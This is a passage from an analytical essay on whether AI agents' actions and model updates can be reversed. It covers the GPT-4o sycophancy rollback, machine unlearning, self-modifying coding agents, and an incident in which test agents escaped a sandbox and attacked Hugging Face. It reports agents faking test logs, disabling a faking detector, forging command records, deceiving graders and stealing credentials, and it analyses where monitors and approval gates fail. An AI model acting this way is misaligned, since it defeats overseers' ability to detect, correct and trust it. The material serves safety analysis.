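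Requiring a saved copy would therefore not have been enough, because PocketOS had one. The copy also had to be stored where the agent's credentials couldn't reach it. Recovery can also be partial. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

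These cases became news because they were dramatic, so we can't tell from them how often agents lose data or how often undo works. After the Replit incident, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced not only improvements to rollback but also automatic separation of test and live databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### Effects that resist undo

Changes to a database are relatively easy to undo, because a company can copy the data and control who writes it back. It cannot do either with what other people know, believe or own.

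**Disclosure.** Waghmare and Sufi rate the intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Some leaks are still easier to repair than others. If an agent reveals a clinic's password, the clinic can make it useless by changing it, but there is no similar fix when an agent sends a patient's file to the wrong address, because the clinic can't change the patient's diagnosis.

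Changing someone's mind fails all three requirements for exact restoration, because nobody has a full record of what the person believed before, nobody can write the old belief back, and the person may already have acted on the new one. The sender can only try to persuade them again. Suppose an agent wrongly tells 1,000 customers that a rival's car seat is unsafe, and the company sends a correction the next day. If each customer has a 60% chance of reading each message, independently of the other, about 600 read the false claim and about 240 of those never see the correction. Some of the 360 who read both may still distrust the seat, and a few may have already thrown it away.

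A payment leaves a precise record, so it meets the first requirement. It usually fails the second, because the payer can't take money out of someone else's account. Its class depends on who received it. If a regular supplier refunds mistakes for a fixed fee, the payment is R2. If the payer has to ask a bank to intervene, it is closer to R3. If the recipient is a fraudster who has already moved the money abroad, it may be R4, even though the agent used the same tool and command each time.

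An agent that runs a building can reverse its own settings without reversing the physical harm they caused. If it switches off a pharmacy's refrigerator on Friday night, someone can switch it on again on Monday, but the vaccines inside will have spoiled. The pharmacy can buy new vaccines, but that won't cure a patient who has already received a spoiled dose and caught the disease.

In all four cases, the agent may be able to undo its own part of the action. A deleted message, a retracted claim, a cancelled standing order and a restored temperature setting can all look like successful reversals in a log. A developer who counts successful undo commands will therefore overestimate how much harm people can reverse, especially for agents that deal with the public.

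### Whether an undo encourages riskier use

Chan and colleagues worried that an easy undo would make people less careful. For AI agents, this moral hazard is still a hypothesis, but a simple calculation shows when it would matter:

lasting errors = number of actions × error rate × (1 − share of errors undone)

If an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100 errors, and an undo that reverses 80% of errors leaves 20. If the user then stops checking the agent's instructions and the error rate rises to 5%, the agent makes 500 errors and 100 remain after the undo, as many as the agent originally made without it. In general, an undo that reverses a share r of errors stops helping once the number of errors has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is 5 for an undo that reverses 80% of errors and 20 for one that reverses 95%.

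Some extra risk can be worthwhile, since undo is partly meant to let an agent do useful work that would otherwise be too dangerous. The calculation also overstates the benefit of undo in one respect, because it treats all errors as equally serious. A user who gets used to restoring files might also give the agent access to email, where the undo button has no effect.

Waghmare and Sufi provide a small piece of related evidence from simulating a rule that lets an agent add text to a private file without approval if the software has saved a copy first. Across their recorded runs, the rule removed 15 requests for approval, 14 of them from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The saved copies restored the files exactly, and the rules would still have stopped all 29 identifiable attack actions. But each of those 14 requests would have given a person a chance to notice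 that something was wrong. Because the simulation tested a written rule, it doesn't show whether people would also relax approval when a backup exists.

Anthropic's study is only loosely relevant. Digital Watch reports that users gave its coding agent more autonomy as they came to trust it, but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. So people can give an agent more freedom and still watch it. But trust that comes from experience may differ from trust that comes from an undo button, because experience teaches users where the agent tends to fail. A company could test this by giving the button to a random half of its users, then comparing what each group allowed the agent to do and how often they checked its work.

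## Whether a change to the AI itself can be undone

Many of an agent's effects on other people are permanent, but its developer can restore the model's old weights exactly from a checkpoint. To run the old model as before, the developer also needs the code and instructions that went with those weights. To resume training as though the change had never happened, the developer needs a few more records, such as the running averages the training software keeps and the point training had reached in the data. A checkpoint can include all of these.

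### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI used this kind of undo on ChatGPT in April 2025, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

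The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

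Before release, the update did generally well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial based on what users like is a poor way to catch sycophancy, because flattery can raise the score.

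OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used the new version and what they said about it, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that on Tuesday 29 April the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users.

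The undo worked and took less than a week from the first release, but it could not change the conversations people had already had. Neowin reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users. If only one in 100,000 of them had acted on bad advice from the new version, that would be 5,000 people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received lines including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". A better model on Tuesday would have done little to help a real patient who received that answer on Saturday. In its account, OpenAI describes many changes to its testing, but no attempt to find or help people the update had affected.

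A rollback also brings back whatever was wrong with the earlier version. The earlier version of GPT-4o wasn't free of sycophancy either, and OpenAI says it had been discussing that risk for some time before the update.

### Why it is hard to remove only one change

OpenAI removed the flattery by restoring the whole previous version, so it also lost the fresher data. Developers would often prefer to remove one bad change and keep everything they added later. Training makes this difficult because each step starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced.

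Suppose a developer trains a model in ten steps. In simple notation, each step does this:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + uₜ(wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ stands for the weights after step t, and uₜ(w) is the adjustment that the data in step t would make to a model with weights w. The final model is therefore:

w₁₀ = w₂ + u₃(w₂) + u₄(w₃) + … + u₁₀(w₉)

Now suppose the data in step 3 turns out to be bad. Subtracting u₃(w₂) from the final weights would not remove all of its effects, because the training software calculated the next adjustment, u₄(w₃), for a model that had already learned from that data. Without step 3, that adjustment would have been u₄(w₂), and steps 5 through 10 would also have started from different weights.

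Subtracting a training step's change from the final weights can give the wrong result. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a target at each step. With targets of 8, 16 and 4, the weight goes from 0 to 4, then to 10, then to 7. The second step added 6, so subtracting that change from the final weight gives 1. If the developer had skipped the second step, the weight would have ended at 4, because the first step would already have brought it to the third target. The subtraction removes too much because the third step had already reversed half of the second step's change.

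In this tiny example, anyone can calculate the right correction, which is to subtract 3 instead of 6. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that nobody has an efficient way to do the same for a large neural network. The dependable method is to go back to the checkpoint from just before the bad step and repeat the later steps. If step 3 of 10 was the bad one, that means repeating seven steps, and a developer with no checkpoint has to repeat all nine good ones.

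Even then, the developer won't get the exact model it would have had. Training usually takes the data in a random order, and processors working in parallel don't always finish in the same order. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning a record as successful if the models that could result have the same probability distribution as those that could result from training without the record.

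### Retraining on separated data

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) that does this with less computation. Suppose a company has a million customer records.

1. It divides them into 20 separate groups, called shards, of 50,000 records each.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, so no model learns from another's records.
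3. It divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000 records, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it combines the answers of all 20 models, for example by majority vote.

If a customer asks the company to delete her record, 19 of the models need no retraining because they were not trained on it. If the record is in slice 41 of the remaining shard, the company restores the checkpoint from before slice 41 and repeats only the last ten stages without her record. This is exact unlearning, because no part of the new system was trained on her record.

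With this method, the company may have to store 1,000 checkpoints, and the model may be less accurate. On two simple tasks, using 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues made unlearning 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition test, the method was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model that had already learned from other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything the starting model had learned.

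The method also works best for occasional requests. Once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards, most of the shards need retraining, and the benefit of separating them disappears. Researchers still develop versions of the method. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, applies one to convolutional networks, a type of model common in image recognition. The method suits leading language models less well, because much of their ability comes from training one large model on all the text. Splitting that text among 20 smaller models would probably make each of them much worse.

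### Training a model to forget

Developers of language models more often try approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. Ordinary training makes the text in the training data more probable. The simplest version of approximate unlearning makes the unwanted text less probable, usually over a small number of training steps so that the model doesn't lose too many other abilities.

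Unlearning doesn't reliably produce the model that retraining without the unwanted data would have. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained models of between one billion and 14 billion weights on the same four sets of data, but in different orders. The set containing examples of refusing unsafe requests came first, second, third or last. They then used the same procedure to make every model unlearn the refusals. The effect on the models' accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20% with the order of training. For a simplified kind of model, Yu and colleagues proved that the gap between two versions trained in different orders eventually grows exponentially as unlearning continues, so they can't both match the retrained model.

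The models generally forgot most slowly when the refusals came last in training. Developers will often want to remove the most recent change, but they can do that easily by restoring a checkpoint, since there is no later training to lose. The results apply only to methods that use only the data to be forgotten. A method that also uses the data the developer wants to keep, or one that prepares for unlearning during training, as SISA does, might do better.

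The unwanted material can also come back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that an unlearned model tends to recover the forgotten text when a developer trains it further on harmless data that doesn't contain that text. The paper's title identifies syntax as the hidden cause. A hospital that had removed one patient's letters from a model might therefore revive them months later by training it on new letters with similar sentences. A model that had never learned from the originals shouldn't be able to recover them, so the unlearned model had evidently kept something from them. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that researchers can often recover knowledge that a model has supposedly forgotten.

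*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, distinguishes between suppressing an answer and removing the influence of the information behind it. A model that refuses to give a patient's address may still have the address in its weights, so a developer can easily mistake the refusal for forgetting. Asking the model directly wouldn't show the difference, but attempts to extract the address or retrain the model might.

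Unlearning also requires someone to know what the model should forget. That is simple when a patient asks a hospital to delete her file, but much harder when the problem is a behavior or a goal, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a model's capabilities may come from records that nobody can identify. OpenAI could not have fixed GPT-4o by deleting a list of sycophantic documents, since the fault seems to have come from a combination of rewards. Going back to a checkpoint is more dependable than unlearning for such faults, provided the developer knows roughly when the fault began and has a checkpoint from before then.

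### What a checkpoint leaves out

Restoring a model's weights leaves an agent's separate memory unchanged. Xu and colleagues warn that information removed from a model can survive in the agent's memory, search indexes and temporary copies, and that the agent may pick it up again. Suppose a sycophantic assistant saves a note that a user's business plan is brilliant and that she should resign from her job. If the restored model later reads that note, it may continue to give the same advice. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

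The changed model may also have helped to train another one. OpenAI says it trains its models partly on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If a faulty model wrote some of those responses, rolling it back does not fix the models that learned from them. Checking the text may not help either, because a trait can pass through text that looks harmless. The developer would need a record of which model wrote each piece of training data, and would then face the problem of removing one step from the middle of another model's training. This is one argument for a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next.

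A rollback also can't change other people's copies of published weights. Discussing the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that with an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back". If OpenAI had published the sycophantic weights, it could have released better ones later, but everyone with a copy would have had to choose to install them. Some would already have trained the model further and shared their own versions, which OpenAI might not know about.

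Unlearning before release gives only limited protection. If a developer trains a model to forget how to make a poison and then publishes the weights, anyone can train it further, and research on relearning suggests that this may restore some of the forgotten material. Leaving the material out of the original training data is safer, but the developer has to do that before anyone knows how the finished model will behave.

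The permanence of open weights can also benefit users, because a company can't take away a model that they depend on. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. Technically, this was another successful undo, since OpenAI still had the model and could run it. But it also shows that the public may resist when a developer replaces a model, even if the model itself does nothing to prevent the change.

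In April, the company and the users who complained both favoured a rollback, but a company and its users won't always agree. The people who tried the sycophantic update before its release had seemed to like it, and many more might have come to rely on it if it had stayed in place for a year. A developer that expects to have to undo an update therefore has a reason to do so early, before people build habits or businesses around it.

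### A system that rewrites its own code

OpenAI decided when to change GPT-4o and could save a copy first, but some experimental systems change themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a well-known example. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

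The system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent rewrites the code around it:

1. An archive starts with one simple agent.
2. The software picks an agent from the archive to be a parent. It favours agents that score well and have produced few others, but every agent has some chance.
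3. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and makes the change in a new version of its code.
4. The software tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the software discards it.

On SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software, the first agent solved 20% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

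The ability to undo changes, which the archive provides, contributed to these gains. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the system could return to any earlier agent and try something else. It could also continue from an agent that had got worse, and the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent include two that lowered performance.

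Removing one old change is still a problem, though a smaller one than with weights. One early agent in the SWE-bench run introduced a better way to edit files, and many later agents built on it. If the researchers had found a fault in that change, going back to the agent before it would have meant losing all the later agents built on it. But the changes are readable code, so a programmer might be able to remove the faulty lines and keep the rest, as long as nothing added later depends on them.

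### What the record of versions exposed

The record also exposed misbehaviour. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it developed with university researchers, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of its code passing tests it had never run. The agent then read the log and went on as though its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this, and ran it for 150 rounds with a score that rewarded agents for not faking tool use. To detect faking, the researchers had the code insert markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the agent's ordinary writing, it was only imitating tool use. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two changes by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the test could no longer detect faking. Another agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem.

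The researchers caught the cheat because they had a record of every change and could read what the agent had altered. If they had chosen a version to restore by score alone, they would have restored the agent that disabled the test instead of the more honest one. An archive gives people versions to return to, but someone still has to judge which is sound, using evidence the agents could not tamper with. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was left visible.

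The archive also has to be outside the system's control. In this study, the agents could not edit the software that maintained the archive and chose the parents. Zhang and colleagues say they left that software fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they suggest letting future agents improve it. That could make the search more efficient, but an agent that can edit the archive could also delete the version people would need to restore, and it may have a reason to prevent them from restoring it.

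A successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), takes a step in this direction by letting agents also rewrite the procedure by which they propose improvements. The researchers still controlled the tests and the choice of parents in the main experiments, but they tried making the choice of parents editable in a preliminary one. What the agents learned about improving themselves carried over to new work. Agents that had practised on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots started with a score of zero at grading mathematical proofs, and after 50 rounds their best descendants reached 0.63. Descendants of the original agent typically stayed at zero after the same number of rounds. A fault in the improvement procedure might carry over in the same way, so a developer might have to look for it well beyond the task where it first appeared.

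These agents also wrote software to track their own performance and notes on which versions had done best and why. The notes help the agents improve, but a later version can rewrite them, so they are a poor basis for a rollback. The researchers kept separate logs of every instruction, change and test result for people to audit.

They also warn that such systems could change much faster than people can check them. The 2025 system took about two weeks to produce 80 versions on SWE-bench. A programmer could read that many, roughly six a day, but nobody could read 6,000 a day. Some agents don't pause between versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Unless separate software saves a copy before each change, people may find a fault in such an agent and have no earlier version to restore.

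## Whether people notice in time to use the undo

A saved version helps only if somebody notices the fault while restoring that version can still fix the problem. Reading an agent's reasoning also has to happen in time. If a monitor finds a plan to email a customer list to a stranger before the email goes out, the company can block it. An hour after it goes out, the company can warn its customers but can't get the list back. The two safeguards therefore depend on each other and on how quickly people respond.

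### How much an agent does before anyone reacts

The figures in this example are invented. An agent takes 600 actions an hour, 5% of them can't be reversed, and reviewers read its work half an hour after it happens. If the agent goes wrong, the number of irreversible actions it takes before the first warning is:

actions per hour × irreversible share × delay in hours = 600 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 15

The expected number of irreversible actions falls in proportion to the reviewers' delay, but it drops below one only if they are less than two minutes behind.

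An approval gate would stop all 15 mistakes if the reviewer recognised them. It would also require a decision every two minutes for as long as the agent ran. A company with ten such agents would need one every 12 seconds.

The company could instead hold each irreversible action for half an hour, so that the reviewers can catch up before it takes effect. About 15 actions would be waiting at any time, and nobody would have to approve them one by one. The delay would be fine for a newsletter but too long for an auction bid, and it would greatly slow any job in which each step depends on somebody's reply to the last one.

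### Multiplying the chances

To put a fault right, people have to notice it, they have to notice it in time, and the damage has to be recoverable. Suppose, again for illustration, that people notice 90% of faults, that they notice 80% of those in time, and that they can then reverse the damage in 70% of cases. The chance that all three happen is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

People therefore put right only about half of the faults, even though each step usually works.

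This is correct if the developer measured each percentage among the faults that got through the step before. A developer is more likely to have three separate averages, from a test of its monitor, a log of its response times and a review of its backups. Multiplying those can be badly misleading if the faults that are hard to see are also hard to reverse, and there is some reason to expect this. People quickly notice a deleted database because the business stops, and they can restore the data from a backup. Copying the database doesn't interrupt the business, so it is harder to notice, and a backup can't retrieve the copy.

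Suppose there are 100 faults, of which 80 are conspicuous and 20 are hidden:

| | Conspicuous faults | Hidden faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people notice | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that they notice in time | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that they can reverse the damage | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| Chance of all three | 76.5% | 2% | 61.6% |

The first three averages are the same as before. People now fix about 62 of the faults instead of 50, because the failures overlap, and many of the faults that nobody notices would have been irreversible anyway. But they fix fewer than one of the 20 hidden faults. If a hidden fault does ten times as much damage as a conspicuous one, people repair only about 23% of the total damage. Multiplying the averages therefore greatly overestimates how many of the worst faults people fix and how much of the total damage they repair, even though it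 underestimates how many faults they fix overall.

The first percentage is also hard to measure, because nobody can count unnoticed faults. A developer can plant faults and see how many its monitor finds, but planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. They were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives these dates:

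| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert follows the failure of an internal service. Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it, and they take it offline |
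| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests, about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

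OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week after the attack had ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this happened when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, even though it could see only what the agents did to its systems, while OpenAI had their reasoning.

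Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in and reached people who could have stopped the test, so at least that failure was one of judgment, not detection. OpenAI says that even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

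The company did use an undo on 5 and 6 July. It replaced the damaged service with a fresh one, which wiped the old message board, and it blocked the route the agents had used to take control. Two days later, agents had found another way to leave messages. Rebuilding the service had not changed what these agents had learned in training, which, according to OpenAI, took place while the old message board was available.

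The later clean-up had similar limits. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 stores of files that agents had used for messages. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But agents had already downloaded four of its private code repositories and some private data, and rebuilding the machines couldn't retrieve those copies. The delay also allowed another break-in on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the internal service.

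The attack was slow enough for people to interrupt. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took just under 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage.

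The delay was much longer in another OpenAI case in 2026, which involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on 18 June, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, at least six weeks later. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI found out, and couldn't start its own response until then. If an agent had altered a record on 18 June, a 30-day snapshot of the kind that Fokou's software keeps by default would have expired before OpenAI found out.

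### Readable messages with few readers

Requiring human-readable language would not have changed much at Hugging Face, because the agents mostly used it already. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt was working with them on contract. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

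Most of the messages were in clipped English. An early one ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent meant that no other part of its target program used the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit, and that it wanted suggestions. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model doing similar work. The investigators found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

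The agents' reasoning was often much more explicit. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test. OpenAI also says the models wrote openly about trying to deceive the program they thought would grade them.

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' reasoning, but mainly where its staff used models for coding, not in research runs like these tests. It has since extended them to the training and testing of its leading models. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how open the agents were. But OpenAI was judging its own monitor on an incident it had already studied closely, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. The response to an earlier alert might also have been the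 same as the response to the one on 27 June.

Under a new procedure meant to deal with this, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The invented agent could still take 30 irreversible actions in that hour. Staff who are unsure now have to stop the test instead of letting it run, and that change is probably worth more than the deadlines. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

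The incident is another reason to read agents' reasoning as well as the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they examined had forged part of their record to show one command while they ran another. All the forgeries they found were small trials. A rollback that relied on a forged record could reverse the wrong action and leave the real one in place. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, so the investigators could check the record against it. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the two reports describe different logs.

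### AI monitors that read at scale

People could not have read all of this as it happened. One person would need about 13 working weeks to read the roughly 63,000 messages at 30 seconds each, leaving out the files. The agents' reasoning and actions filled around 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if they averaged only two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years.

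AI monitors can read much faster than people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system for sorting security signals first detected the attack. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. But fast detection helps little if the person who has to act on the warning doesn't see it soon. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

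Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents for most of their reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They say the investigation would have been impossible in the time they had without the agents. But the agents made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for forged records missed an agent that the investigators knew had forged some. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people had trouble checking.

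The AI readers also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that some readers were lying. They saw no specific sign of it but doubted they would have noticed. Using a different company's model as the reader might reduce this risk, although models trained on similar text may share some blind spots.

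OpenAI now uses AI monitors to check all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, even though Astra's reasoning gives them less information than Sol's did. OpenAI says this has a "significant compute cost", but its overview gives no figure, and no rates of missed misbehaviour or false alarms for the system in use. OpenAI treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on training the model to behave well.

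The share of bad jobs a monitor catches and the share of good jobs it wrongly flags both matter because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a developer's agents do a million jobs a day, and ten involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones would catch nine of the ten but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Spending half an hour on each alarm would take about 63 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The developer could set the monitor to raise fewer alarms, but the monitor would then probably miss more of the bad jobs. Without both rates, outsiders can't tell whether a monitor's warnings are few enough for people to act on.

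An AI can also check an action before it happens, which avoids the delay. OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission and, if the action looks risky, blocks it or asks the user. In early experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. A model can easily handle thirty decisions an hour. But OpenAI has not said how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged, and the reviewer would pass some difficult cases to a person.

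### Approving by habit

A person who gets too many of these requests may start to approve them without reading. This is a common objection to approval gates, and Fokou's design limits the number of requests partly for this reason. There is little direct evidence on how often people do this with AI agents.

The best available figures come from Waghmare and Sufi, who tested rules that would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. They applied the rules to recordings of past runs, so nobody had to answer the requests, and the results don't show how many a real user would have approved without checking.

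The results show why a developer can't simply ask less often. A rule that asked only about the most severe actions would have made 1,087 requests in the same runs, 43% fewer than the full rules. But it would have caught only nine of the 29 identifiable attack actions, while the full rules would have caught all 29. The full rules are clearly safer if people read every request carefully, but some of that advantage disappears if the extra requests make people careless. Nobody has measured how much.

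Approving requests without reading them properly could let many harmful actions through. The approver in the invented example makes 240 decisions in an eight-hour day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, she will see one about every four working days, and nearly everything she approves will be fine. Suppose she recognises 95% of harmful requests when she reads them properly, but reads only half of them properly. She would then stop about 48% of the harmful actions, and the company's records would show that a person had approved the rest.

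Users of Anthropic's coding agent gave it more freedom as they came to trust it, but this finding doesn't settle whether people approve its requests out of habit. Someone who does may believe they are still in control, unlike someone who turns off the requests and knows that nobody is checking. A company could measure the habit directly by occasionally adding fake requests that any careful reader would refuse and that do nothing if approved, then counting how many are approved.

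## Whether rules could hold developers to either safeguard

So far, both safeguards have depended mostly on what developers choose to do. A developer that would rather not know whether its staff approve requests by habit can skip the test. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company tests monitorability during training and before release, and requires a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. These are the company's own practices, and it could relax them if a rival got ahead. To bind a developer that wanted to relax its practices, a rule would have to set requirements that an outsider could check.

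Early proposals were much looser. Korbak and colleagues left the final decision to developers, so a developer could weigh the effect on monitorability, decide that speed mattered more, and still be following the advice. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, came out in May 2026 and draws on 25 interviews with experts. It likewise recommended that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on.

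The dispute over Astra showed the problem with leaving the details open. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if Astra used loops, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. But Korbak and colleagues' advice gave no number of loops or layers, so OpenAI could reply that it had kept the loops limited. Kokotajlo called for an industry standard partly in response to this problem, and he wanted "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

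### Four ways to write a language rule

A regulator could ban particular designs, such as looped transformers or models that feed vectors back in place of words. An inspector could check compliance by reading the code that defines the model. But the ban would treat one extra loop the same as a thousand, and it would cover only the designs on its list. A ban on loops wouldn't cover Prefix Sliding, a technique Kahn describes that keeps the prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of those in between. A monitor could then lose part of the record unless the developer saved a copy. A developer could also follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. If the rule forbade running the same layer twice, the developer could store two copies of the layer, let training make them slightly different, and run one after the other.

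A cap on serial depth would limit how much hidden computation a model can do between readable words, whatever its design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released software that automatically calculates an upper bound on the depth of any neural network. A regulator could use this bound to confirm that a model complies, because if the bound is below the cap, the true depth must be too.

Suppose the cap is 20,000 operations. The 100-layer model from the earlier examples has a depth of 8,600, so it passes. It would also pass if it ran all its layers twice, for a depth of 17,200, as would an ordinary model with 200 layers. Running the layers three times would give 25,800 and break the rule. Reasoning in vectors for 1,000 passes would reach about 430 times the cap. A developer can do this arithmetic before training starts, so a regulator could object before anyone had spent much money on the model.

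The easiest way to cheat would be to stretch the meaning of "readable", since the count restarts at each readable token. Sheffield and colleagues try to prevent this with four conditions:

- The model must have started out by learning to produce material that people can understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
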